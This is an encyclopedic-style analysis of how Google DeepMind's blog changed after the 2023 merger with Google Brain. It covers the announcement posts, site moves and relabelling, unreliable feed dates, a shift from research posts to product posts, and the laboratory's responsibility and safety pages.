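# The Google DeepMind blog since the 2023 merger with Google Brain

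## The merger announcement of April 2023

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, based in London. It builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products, and does scientific research, most famously on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratory runs a blog on its website, where it announces models, summarises research and sets out its safety policies. Until April 2023 the blog belonged to DeepMind, a research company that Google's parent owned but kept somewhat separate from Google's products. That month Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an AI research team inside Google, and the combined unit took over the blog.

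### The two laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, and after Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, DeepMind remained a separate business within the group. In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, a podcast interview from July 2023 (Patel, 2023), Hassabis said this was because the terms of the sale gave DeepMind its own task, research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that "has all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". DeepMind was also meant to speed up science. It tested its research on games, because they generate plenty of data and the score gives a clear objective. This work produced AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go. DeepMind published such work on deepmind.com.

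Google Brain started in 2011 and belonged to Google Research, the company's computer science division, so its results appeared on Google's research blog. Brain produced TensorFlow, a software library for training neural networks, and the Transformer, the network design that ChatGPT and its competitors use. Brian Kihoon Lee, a Brain researcher whom Google laid off in January 2023, described the team in *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023). Researchers there largely chose their own problems (Lee's team worked on machine learning for smell), and Brain often had more papers at the top conferences than entire universities. Lee thought Google tolerated this partly for prestige and partly because researchers who quit would take the knowledge with them anyway. A subtler motive was that open papers on language processing pulled the field in a direction that suited Google, one of the few companies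 able to bring the results to a billion people.

DeepMind worked differently from Google Brain. According to *Inside Google's AI culture clash*, a May 2023 newsletter from The Verge, Hassabis would assemble teams to work on problems chosen from above, and researchers complained that they needed layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. Hassabis took charge of both groups in the merger.

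OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine, as The Next Web recalled in its report on the merger. ChatGPT's use of the transformer, which Brain had invented, probably added to the alarm. Lee's case for open publication also weakened because OpenAI, with Microsoft behind it, could now reach as many users as Google.

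The two labs were already moving closer together before the announcement. In February 2023 Alphabet said it would move DeepMind from "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, to its corporate costs. *Playing catch up in A.I.* (Alba and Love, 2023) connected this change with the merger. In March the news site The Information reported that Brain and DeepMind were working together on a secret project named Gemini, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*.

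Hassabis called ChatGPT an indirect cause of the merger. He told Patel that several labs had language models of roughly equal ability at the time, and that the surprise was how much the public wanted them. This demand confirmed for him that AI was ready to move from the laboratory into products, which called for more computing power in one place and fewer overlapping projects. Fortune (2026) later also cited the "enormous compute power" that models like Gemini need. Hassabis's version is a participant's account, and it is closer to the rivalry explanation than it sounds, since ChatGPT revealed the public demand.

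### The two posts

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023 in two blog posts. *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), published on DeepMind's blog under the label "Company", reproduced Hassabis's note to his staff. *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis), published on Google's company-wide blog, The Keyword, included what both Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had written to employees. The DeepMind post did not include Pichai's note, but in it Hassabis asked staff to read "Sundar's note" for the rest of the announcement. The text of the DeepMind post is the same on the blog's old site, deepmind.com, and its current one.

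Hassabis's note is mostly about pace. The unit must work with "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and "simplify the way we make decisions". It will work closely with Google's Product Areas, the divisions that run its products, and Eli Collins joins the leadership as vice president of product. Hassabis also announces a Scientific Board, headed by Koray Kavukcuoglu, "to oversee research progress and direction of the unit". *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the laboratory in August 2026, when Hassabis became the laboratory's chairman. Five people, including Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Legg, were to choose the board's members within days. Hassabis does not say whether the board could stop a project or only advise on it.

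Pichai sets out the division of labour in his note. Hassabis, as chief executive of the new unit, leads the development of "our most capable and responsible general AI systems". Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, becomes Google's Chief Scientist, reports to Pichai and heads the most important technical projects, "the first of which will be a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". (A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.) James Manyika leads Google Research, which continues without Brain.

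Pichai calls Dean's new role "elevated" in the post. Two people familiar with the change told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, but the post doesn't mention a move out of management.

The introductions to the two posts are almost word for word the same, and both describe changes that will "accelerate our progress in AI". DeepMind's blog adds that the changes will help Google develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly". The Keyword has "more safely and responsibly", and Pichai repeats the comparative in the body of his note. Taken literally, Google's version means that one laboratory will build AI more safely than two did, while DeepMind's only describes a manner of working. Neither man argues for the stronger claim, though one could argue, for example, that a single lab can put every model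 through the same tests. The difference in wording is thin evidence that the two leaderships disagreed about anything, since an editor may simply have cut the "more".

Hassabis and Pichai also use different terms for the goal. Hassabis begins in 2010, when general AI sounded like science fiction, and later writes that AI "and ultimately AGI" could bring one of the greatest transformations in history. Pichai writes "general AI" twice but never "AGI", and he begins with Search, YouTube, Gmail and the camera in Google's phones.

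This is easy to overstate. Hassabis promises products too, and in conversation with Patel he treated "general AI" and "AGI" as the same thing. He also argued there that the work needed for better products largely overlaps with the work needed for AGI, because both a really useful assistant and AGI need planning, memory and reasoning. He added that something like AGI within a decade would not surprise him. The staff note contains neither the argument nor the estimate.

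Hassabis and Pichai say almost nothing in their notes about how safety work would be organised. Both use the word "safely", but neither uses "safety". Neither names a person in charge of it, mentions DeepMind's existing safety researchers, or describes a check that a new model would have to pass. The closest detail is that Pichai lists "responsible AI" among the subjects that stay with Google Research, alongside others such as algorithms and quantum computing. Companies use the term for work on problems such as bias, misuse and inaccurate output. On the day of the merger, Google therefore kept its Responsible AI researchers in a separate division from the one assigned to build its most capable models.

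### How outsiders read it

Most of the press saw the merger as an attempt to catch up. Alba and Love, writing for Bloomberg, called it Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Gizmodo's *Call Me 'DeepBrain'* compared the company to a student who wakes up late and crams for a test, and contrasted Pichai's emphasis on responsibility with a Bloomberg report from the same week. According to that report, Google employees who had tried Bard, the company's first answer to ChatGPT, described it as "worse than useless", and managers overruled staff who wanted to hold it back. Gizmodo also reported that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired, saw some good in the merger because Brain's reputation had suffered and the team had struggled to hire and keep people.

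Other writers focused more on what DeepMind was giving up. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested that DeepMind might no longer exist as an independent unit. The Decoder wrote of the end of an era and wondered whether research outside large multimodal models, and open-source projects like AlphaFold 2, would still get resources. The Verge noted that DeepMind had tried to win more independence from Google and failed in 2021, and that the timing of the merger shocked employees on both sides. One DeepMind researcher joked on Twitter that DeepMind might be the only company Google had ever acquired twice. Lee thought that both labs had lost, and expected cancelled projects and departures. Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's Chancellor, was pleased that the merged unit would be based in the UK.

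Hassabis disputed part of this. He told Patel that Pichai had not simply handed down the decision, which came out of discussions among the leaders of the groups concerned, and that the two cultures were more alike than reporters had suggested. He pointed out that DeepMind had never had to become a business of its own, and that its applied team had put its technology into Google products hundreds of times. This fairly corrects the picture of a secluded research institute. It doesn't really answer the point about independence, because Hassabis also agreed that DeepMind was now "more tightly integrated" with the product side, which he saw as an advantage.

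On forums about the risks of advanced AI, the words about speed drew the most attention. Colbourn (2023) opened a thread titled *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain* on the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whose users worry that AI could cause human extinction. He described the merger as "tragic news". He counted seven uses of "responsible" and "responsibly" in Google's announcement, dismissed them as "corporate safetywashing" and called for a worldwide moratorium on AGI.

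A more favourable reading was that if Google was going to build such systems anyway, it was better to have someone in charge who took the danger seriously. Hassabis had some claim to that description, since by July he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A commenter in the thread, "rime", came close to this view, saying they too would want to run such a lab if they thought it was going to exist regardless. But rime had also listed the phrases about acceleration in Hassabis's note, which left them unsure how much he cared about safety.

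Colbourn replied that somebody very high up has to turn the steering wheel at some point, and that a worried executive should quit in public. David Mathers, another participant, questioned whether the leaders were hiding any alarm. Perhaps they believed that dangerous systems were a long way off, or that ordinary precautions would bring the risk below 0.01%. The disagreement depends on what Hassabis privately expected and on what Google would have done without him. Readers can't learn either from a note meant to rally employees, and rime conceded as much about "PR-speak" in general.

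### Gemini and the second reorganisation

The promise of multimodal models was the easiest to check, and Google kept it in under eight months. It previewed Gemini at its developer conference in May 2023 and released the first version on 6 December. Neither note of 20 April had used the name, although the joint project was already under way. In 2026 Hassabis, who was still running the unit, spoke well of the merger. He told Fortune in February that Google was "reaping the rewards" of combining the groups, and in April he described a return to an "entrepreneurial" way of working, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

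Google reconsidered where responsibility work belonged a year after the merger. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future*, another note to employees on The Keyword, that Google would bring all its model-building teams together in Google DeepMind, including those that had stayed in Google Research after the merger. He said this would concentrate the work that uses the most computing power and give each product area a single place to go for models. Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computing), the foundations of machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

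In the same note, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and ...". This reversed his own arrangement of April 2023, when the same reason would have applied just as well. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, a central Google department where the company was putting more money into testing. Pichai wrote that the changes would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". He did not say how many people moved, who would lead them, or how they would work with the safety researchers DeepMind already had.

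## How the site moved and was rearranged

The post that announced the merger has had three addresses. Hassabis first published it on DeepMind's site, under deepmind.com/blog. The laboratory later moved to a new site, where the post was under deepmind.google/discover/blog, and then shortened the path to deepmind.google/blog. Neither move changed the post's text or category label. Google DeepMind listed it under "Company" in September 2025, and that label was still at the top of the page in July 2026, next to the date, 20 April 2023.

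The laboratory gave some other posts new labels. The blog's feed (the machine-readable list of recent posts) has the wrong dates for many posts from the summer of 2025, so it is not a reliable record of when the laboratory made its announcements that summer.

### Dating the moves

The site probably moved from deepmind.com to deepmind.google in the autumn of 2023. Google DeepMind's *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, posted on 29 August 2023, still had a deepmind.com address. The new site was running by the time Google wrote its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update*, which links to a page about Gemini on deepmind.google.

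Two documents from late October fall inside this gap. Before the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November, the UK government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed the replies on 27 October. Google DeepMind's reply is its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text, but it collected its copy in September 2024, so the copy doesn't show where the statement first appeared. A version of the government's page from the week of 27 October 2023, with its original link, would be better evidence.

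The other document is Google DeepMind's *A glimpse of the next generation of AlphaFold*, published on 31 October 2023. Its entry on daily.dev, a site where programmers share links, gives deepmind.google as the source. If somebody shared that link when the post was new, the move happened between 29 August and 31 October. But the entry has no date, and daily.dev may have recorded the address that an older link redirected to.

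Old links kept working for a while. A copy of the merger post at its deepmind.com address dates from April 2024, months after the new site opened, so the laboratory must have either kept the old pages up or redirected visitors to the new ones. Citing a deepmind.com link therefore doesn't mean that a writer read the post before the move.

The blog moved from deepmind.google/discover/blog to deepmind.google/blog about two years later. The longer address was in use in September 2025, and Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, fetched the blog from the shorter one on 20 March 2026. DeepMind had also changed its addresses before the merger. In December 2021 it published *Language modelling at scale*, a post about its language model Gopher, at a deepmind.com address with an extra "article" folder in the path. The domain and the ending of that post's address have both since changed.

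The laboratory also got a new visual identity after the merger. According to Stash Magazine's *Deep Inside the DeepMind Rebrand With someform Studio*, the London agency MultiAdaptor and the Berlin studio someform built an app that lets the laboratory's designers make 3D images in a common style. Someform based its design elements on aspects of artificial general intelligence. The merger post now opens with a picture of floating, glass-like shapes.

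### The menus

In 2024 the site's main menu had five headings: About, Research, Technologies, Impact and Discover. The blog was under Discover. The page on responsibility and safety, which is undated and open to revision, was under About. Technologies covered the laboratory's models and tools. In June 2024, for example, the *SynthID* page had a web address under "technologies".

By July 2026 Google DeepMind's site map had four headings: Models, Research, Science and About. Models listed the Gemini family first, then systems that generate video, music and images. It also included SynthID, although that is a watermarking tool and not a model in the usual sense. The *Responsibility & Safety* page was still under About, but its address had changed since February 2025. About also included the laboratory's podcast and its partnerships with governments.

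The first thing visitors saw on the site changed from a description of the organisation in 2024 to its models in 2026. This fits the purpose of the merger, but it is weak evidence of the laboratory's priorities. Web designers tend to put first whatever most visitors come for, and by 2026 that was probably Gemini.

The site map has no entry for the blog as a whole, but it links to individual posts as the reference pages for particular systems. Six of the seven entries under Research lead to blog posts, including those on CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws in software, and MuZero, a game-playing program. The description of the Research heading mentions safety evaluations and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), but none of the seven entries is about alignment.

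The blog's own page is now headed "News". In the copy that Longterm Wiki fetched in March 2026, the first link under the heading goes to The Keyword, as do many other entries. One of them, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025), explains how users can check whether Google's AI made an image. Kohli works at Google DeepMind, and Richardson runs Trust and Safety for Google. Their post is on The Keyword, but the DeepMind feed lists it with a deepmind.google address. The addresses in the feed therefore don't reliably show which blog a post belongs to, and a reader who wants to separate DeepMind's writing from Google's has to open each link.

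### New labels on old posts

Each post has a category label, and Google DeepMind has changed the labels on posts that were years old. In a copy of the blog from 14 May 2025, the SynthID post of August 2023 was under "Technologies" and the AlphaFold preview of October 2023 was under "Research". By the summer of 2026, both were under "Science".

The new labels appeared in mid-2025. By 7 August, Google DeepMind had put "Science" on an older post about controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. By 22 September, it was using "Models" for posts from 2024, such as the announcements of the video generator Veo and a faster version of Gemini. Those posts were probably under "Technologies" before, but the copies from May and September have no posts in common, so comparing them can't confirm this. The dates are also approximate, because all three copies come from addresses on Google's hosting service,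 each tied to one version of the site's software, and may have lagged behind what the public saw.

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have relabelled the archive systematically. In June 2026 a 2021 post about AlphaFold's protein predictions was still under "Research", although the AlphaFold preview from 2023 had moved to "Science". A December 2021 post about simulating matter at the quantum scale was under "Research" in the blog's listing but under "Science" in the site map. Some labels were also left over from earlier schemes. In the August 2025 copy, a post about video compression is labelled only "Blog", and in November 2025 one about sports analytics was still under "Impact", a heading from the old menu.

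Any count of posts by label therefore depends on when it was made. A count of science posts from 2023 would have been lower in May 2025 than in the summer of 2026. The laboratory also uses the "science" label broadly, and has applied it to its watermarking tools, which other companies might call a safety measure.

In the November 2025 listing, the sports analytics post and an update on DeepMind's racial justice efforts come between posts from July and May 2021. In the June 2026 listing, neither is there. Google DeepMind may have deleted them, or their dates may have changed, moving them elsewhere in the list. Old listings didn't show dates, while the new one gives the month and year, so a wrong date is now visible and can also put a post in the wrong place.

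### The dates in the feed

Some dates in Google DeepMind's *News* feed are wrong. The copy from 19 June 2026 goes back about a year. It has two posts dated 24 and 25 June 2025, then none for almost four months, then 26 dated between 23 and 25 October 2025.

Many of those 26 posts are clearly older. One announces that Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in July. Another reports a similar result at the finals of a university programming contest, held in early September. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, about a revision of the laboratory's protocols for severe risks, is dated 23 October in the feed, although the press reported the revision in September. An error of a month is serious here because a reader checking whether the new rules were in place before a particular model came out could get the order wrong.

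The likely cause is a migration, in which staff or a script copied existing posts into new publishing software and the software stamped each one with the time of copying. Seven posts in the feed have times within sixteen minutes of each other on the evening of 23 October. They include the launches of a video model, a model that operates a computer and an image editor, which a publicity department would not have scheduled so close together. Older posts also tend to have later times, as if somebody had started with recent posts and worked back. The post about the programming contest, from September, is stamped 00:22 on 24 October, and the one about the Olympiad, from July, is stamped 03:12 the same night. The feed also lists its own address as one at example.com, a placeholder that developers are supposed to replace, which suggests that the software was new.

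The migration is still an inference, since a bulk edit of posts within the old software could have left similar traces. The November 2025 listing also had the old layout, weeks after the supposed migration. That is compatible with a migration if the laboratory filled the new site with posts before opening it to the public, which is common practice.

The feed also has smaller oddities after October 2025. It dates twelve posts to the weekend of 16 and 17 May 2026, and it dates the introduction of Gemini Omni, a major new video model, to a Sunday, when companies rarely announce major products. The feed may record when staff created a page, possibly a few days before they made it public. For most posts the difference is probably small or zero. Kohli and Richardson's post, for example, is dated 20 November 2025 both in the feed and on The Keyword. But the feed alone isn't reliable enough for questions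 that depend on the exact day.

### Pages without dates

Standing pages have the opposite problem, since they have no date. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees about the handover from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu now reports directly to Pichai and oversees the development of Gemini, research on the most advanced models and the Gemini app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

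A copy of the site's About text from November 2026 still lists Hassabis as chief executive. The text was about three months out of date, although Google had announced the change itself and newspapers around the world had covered it. The cause was most likely neglect. The date of a saved page therefore shows only when its text was online, and the arrangement it describes may already have ended by then.

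### How to cite a post

Addresses and labels change, so anyone citing a post should give its full title, which is usually enough to find it again after a move, and the date printed on the post rather than the one in the feed. For posts from the summer or early autumn of 2025, they should compare the printed date with a press report from the time or with the version on The Keyword, if there is one. They should also save a copy in a public web archive and give the date of that copy.

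For the merger post, the citation is *Announcing Google DeepMind*, 20 April 2023, with a saved copy from July 2026. If an argument depends on the post's category label, the label also needs the date of the saved copy. A standing page has only that date, and two copies from different months are better than one because they can reveal a change in wording.

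## What the blog publishes and how it sounds

The merger was meant to bring DeepMind's research closer to Google's products, and The Next Web wrote in 2026 that it had made product releases much more frequent. The blog also shifted toward products. In a count of its posts, those about products rose from none to about four in ten, while the share about research on AI itself fell sharply. The share about science stayed roughly the same.

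### Sorting the posts

The count uses three samples. The first has 28 posts from February 2021 to June 2022, from Google DeepMind's archive listing for 2021 and the page after it. The second has the 24 posts that followed the merger announcement, from April to December 2023. The third has the 100 posts in the blog's June 2026 feed, which cover about a year.

Each post goes into one category according to its title, or the line of description under it where the title is unclear. The laboratory's own labels play no part, because it has changed them. In a copy from April 2024, for example, the releases of Gemini and Gemma (a family of models that anyone can download) are under "Company", so a count by label would have found no model releases at all. The rules are:

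- Safety covers posts about harm from AI or about making AI follow human values. It takes priority, so a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counts as safety.
- Science applications are uses of AI in science, medicine or another technical field. They include new models built for one field, such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA.
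- Releases are models, apps and features for the public or for developers.
- Partnerships are agreements, programmes and new offices.
- Research is work on AI itself, including methods, tests and experimental systems. Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds, is research, but Project Genie, the version for paying subscribers, is a release.

| Type of post | Feb 2021–June 2022 | April–Dec 2023 | Year to June 2026 |
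|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 19 (68%) | 6 (25%) | 14 (14%) |
| Science applications | 6 (21%) | 8 (33%) | 25 (25%) |
| Releases | 0 | 5 (21%) | 41 (41%) |
| Partnerships | 0 | 1 (4%) | 14 (14%) |
| Safety | 1 (4%) | 4 (17%) | 6 (6%) |
| Staff profiles | 2 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 24 | 100 |

Most of the fall in research's share of posts had happened by the end of 2023, when the blog had announced only one version of Gemini. The laboratory now posts far more often. Research and science posts together rose from about two a month after the merger to more than three a month in the latest year. Products therefore gained a larger share of the blog as it grew, and there is no sign that the laboratory cut research posts to make room for them.

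Some posts could reasonably be categorized differently. Nine of the 25 science posts in the feed introduce a new model or tool, such as the weather model WeatherNext 2, and counting them as releases would raise that category to 50. Another six are short case studies of biologists using Co-Scientist, Google's AI research assistant, all dated within a week of its launch post. They describe laboratory work, but they also advertise a product. The strictest count, which excludes both groups, leaves ten science posts.

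Other classification choices matter less. The gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad counts as research because the contest tested the AI. A trial in Sierra Leone of whether a Gemini feature helps pupils learn also counts as research. "Powering the future of robotics in Europe" has no description, so its classification as a partnership is a guess.

The first sample may also make the old blog look more focused on research than it was. The oldest entry in Google DeepMind's listing, from February 2016, announces DeepMind Health, a group that built software for hospitals.

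### How many posts are about safety

By a strict count, the feed has six safety posts. They cover the security of AI agents, funding for research on multi-agent systems, harmful manipulation, the partnership with the AI Security Institute, the Frontier Safety Framework, and Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying what happens inside language models.

Six other posts are borderline. Three are about finding out where an image or other content came from. The other three are about CodeMender, VaultGemma (a model trained to protect the privacy of the people in its data) and FACTS (a test of whether models get facts right). The laboratory labelled an earlier FACTS post "Responsibility & Safety". Counting all six doubles the total to 12 and leaves 37 releases and 12 research posts.

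The share of safety posts fell from 17% to 6% because the number of other posts multiplied. The blog published four safety posts in under eight months of 2023, which is about the same rate as six in a year. A reader scrolling through the blog will still come across them less often.

In a listing from mid-2024, three of 12 posts are labeled "Responsibility & Safety", and a fourth, about the first Gemma Scope, is under "Models". Those months were unusual, though, because they included the first Frontier Safety Framework and an international AI summit in Seoul.

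### The listing of September 2026

By September 2026, releases had become the majority of listed posts, at least by the laboratory's own labels. Of the 25 entries in a third party's cached copy of the listing from 14 September, 13 are labelled "Models", five "Responsibility & Safety", three "Science", one "Research" and one "Company", and two have no label. The only surviving copy of Google DeepMind's own page is a partial one from 28 September, which confirms the labels of six of the 25 entries.

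The five safety entries can't be compared with the six in the feed, because the laboratory uses its safety label loosely. In the copy from 28 September, the label is on a post about ATL Saathi, a project for young innovators in India, and in a November copy it is on a post about a model for detecting scams, built with Singapore's government. Both would be partnerships under the rules above. Other posts fit the label better, such as one in which Google DeepMind (2026) described letting outside organisations test a Gemini model on questions that Google cannot see.

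### What the counts leave out

Google Brain's older posts were on Google's research blog, so the first sample covers only one of the two laboratories that merged. Including its posts would probably not change the share of posts about research much, since Brain was also a research team, but it would raise the number of posts before the merger. Some of the later growth reflects a larger organisation.

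The second problem is that the blog also lists posts from The Keyword, Google's company blog. In the copy that Longterm Wiki fetched in March 2026, six of the first seven entries link there. The other, on DeepMind's own site, looks back at ten years of AlphaGo. The Keyword also has its own Google DeepMind section. Much of the apparent turn to products therefore comes from the decision to list Google's launch posts alongside the laboratory's own. That decision is evidence of how the laboratory wants visitors to see it, but it doesn't show that the researchers write less. The Keyword posts aren't all about products either, since one of the six sets out a way to measure progress towards AGI.

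One launch can also get several posts, while a research project usually gets one. In three posts on 18 November 2025, Google announced Gemini 3, published a guide for developers and introduced Antigravity, a programming tool. Two days later it published two posts about the image generator Nano Banana Pro.

The 2021 listing also lacks the posts on sports analytics and racial justice, which slightly inflates the research share.

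### Research posts and launch posts

The titles changed along with the subjects. Ten of the 100 titles in the feed begin with "Introducing", compared with none of the 28 from 2021 and 2022. Two of the older titles are questions, including "Is Curiosity All You Need?", but none of the newer ones are. Many of the older titles, such as "Melting Pot: an evaluation suite for multi-agent reinforcement learning", read like titles of academic papers.

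The openings differ too. A post from late 2022, "Measuring perception in AI models", starts with a definition of perception, which Google DeepMind called "a significant part of intelligence". Google's "Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash", from August 2026, starts with "our most intelligent workhorse model yet", followed by the facts that the model came three weeks after the previous version and that its introductory price is half that version's price at launch. Between the two posts, the intended reader changes from somebody curious about a problem to a customer deciding whether to switch.

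This pair exaggerates the change, because a launch post serves a different purpose from a research summary. Two posts about weather forecasting make a fairer comparison. In November 2023 the laboratory presented GraphCast as an "AI model for faster and more accurate global weather forecasting". In September 2026 it introduced WeatherNext 3 as "our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model". Both are promotional, and the description of GraphCast also includes the phrase "unprecedented accuracy". But the first title compares the model with weather forecasting in general, while the second, like an advertisement for a new phone, compares it with the laboratory's own earlier models.

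Some newer posts mix the two styles. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) opens with a problem, whereas a 2022 post might have opened with the method. It says that advances in speech technology have not reached sign languages, which number more than 200 and have about 70 million users. It then introduces a "breakthrough model" that turns signing into text, and the features built on it.

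The laboratory has boasted since at least 2022, when it wrote that AI for games had "advanced to a new frontier". In 2023 it wrote that its sorting algorithms would "transform the foundations of computing".

The Decoder reported that Maini, who used to work at DeepMind, described a rule restricting what staff could publish about safety. Maini said that after months of objections, DeepMind relaxed the rule for positively framed content, including a blog post that described the risk of human extinction in friendly language. This is one person's recollection, and the episode may predate the merger. Maini also thinks the gap between what the lab knows and what it tells the public is shrinking, because the evidence is harder to dismiss.

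### Hassabis in 2023 and 2026

Hassabis's two notes to his staff are more closely comparable because they have the same author and audience. In April 2023 he asked for "greater speed" and wrote that AI would "ultimately" become AGI. On 5 August 2026, when he became chairman and handed the unit to Kavukcuoglu, he wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and called the moment "pivotal" in human history.

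He also wrote more about the business, saying that the Gemini app was "rocketing to over 950M monthly users" and that his unit had become "the AI engine room of Google". Pichai gave the same user figure in his accompanying note, added that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 900 million times, and used the word "momentum" three times.

Pichai and Hassabis both wrote "safely" in 2023, but in 2026 neither used that word, "safety" or "responsible". When Pichai listed Kavukcuoglu's duties, he left out the Responsible AI teams, which he had moved into Google DeepMind two years earlier.

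Still, Hassabis sounds more worried in the second note than in the first. He tells staff that it is "critical" to get the next steps right so that "this all goes well for humanity", and gives this as a reason for leaving daily management. A search for the word "safety" would miss this passage. He doesn't say what the right steps are or who at the laboratory should take them.

Outsiders described the same week less positively. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) presented the change as part of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 August that Google's models were not then competitive with the most advanced American ones. Pichai came closest to saying this when he referred to "areas where we need to improve". In a message published in Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), Kavukcuoglu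 promised to "double down" on Gemini, frontier research and products.

The 2026 notes ran on The Keyword. It is uncertain whether DeepMind's blog also carried them. They are not in the partial copies of the blog's listing from September and November, but those copies contain no posts from August. The blog did publish Hassabis's note in 2023.

### Limits on publishing research

DeepMind may also have had less research to summarise on the blog. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

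According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text or images, had to wait six months before publication. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory releasing Google Brain's "transformer papers" now. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* added that, according to the researchers, DeepMind held back findings that made Google's models look weak and findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

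The company told the Financial Times that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A six-month delay is compatible with that statement, so the two sides disagree more about the effect of the rules than about what the rules are.

The blog's contents fit the report quite well. In 2022 DeepMind published a post on how to train the best language model with a fixed amount of computing power, which is useful to any competitor. Among the 14 research posts in the feed, only "Decoupled DiLoCo", about training a model across scattered computers, clearly offers that kind of knowledge. But research posts had already lost most of their share of the blog by the end of 2023, so the rules reported in 2025 can't explain the whole decline. DeepMind also still releases working models, called Gemma, that outsiders can study.

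Research in other sciences seems largely unaffected, as expected if the rules target generative AI. The feed has posts on AlphaFold's first five years, new solutions to old problems in fluid dynamics, and mathematics done with Gemini. Google DeepMind's listing for November 2026 includes a search for new antimicrobial molecules, AlphaGenome 2, and AlphaProof Code, a system for verifying complex software.

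The laboratory may have lost some researchers because of the rules. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 August that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. The figures came from Zeki, whose researchers noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules and thought these might have made the laboratory less attractive. The timing alone doesn't establish that, and the quarter of those leaving in the previous year who went to Anthropic may have had other reasons to prefer it.

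A separate dispute concerns what staff may say in their own names. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November that employees in London were frustrated by contract terms that stop them criticising the company. Dozens of them discussed the clause in a dedicated group, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), which credits The Washington Post. Radar Digital reported Google's reply that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that new recruits now sign different terms. The researchers want Google to change the old contracts as well.

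## The Responsibility and Safety pages

In September 2022, seven months before the merger, DeepMind explained on its blog how it had decided to release AlphaFold. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) described a set of rules, the Operating Principles, and a committee that applied them. Google DeepMind's current page on responsibility and safety has different principles and newer committees, and gives less detail about how the laboratory makes decisions.

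### The Operating Principles

Six of the ten Operating Principles were commitments, such as scientific excellence and sharing knowledge responsibly. In the other four, DeepMind said it would not pursue weapons, surveillance technologies, technologies likely to cause overall harm, or anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The ten principles appear only in the post's illustrations. In the text, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mention applications that "we refuse to pursue" without naming any.

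The Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and policy specialists. They could suggest that a team change its research, slow it down or consult outsiders.

DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts about AlphaFold and concluded from these discussions that the system would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. It had considered leaving AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions out of the release, but the experts convinced it to keep them and label them clearly. The committee then endorsed a plan to publish the code and a free database, which had more than 200 million protein structures by the time of the post.

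DeepMind chose a flattering example, since the benefits were large, the danger seemed small and the review ended in a release. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't mention any project that the committee stopped. Still, readers can follow one decision from the first concerns to the result.

### The councils and the launch forum

On its current *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google DeepMind gives the committee's job to a Responsibility and Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, listed there as chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, chair it. The council is probably the old committee under a new name, because the laboratory calls it "longstanding" and introduces it with almost the same sentence it used for the committee in 2022. Shane Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, leads a second group, the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from powerful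 future systems.

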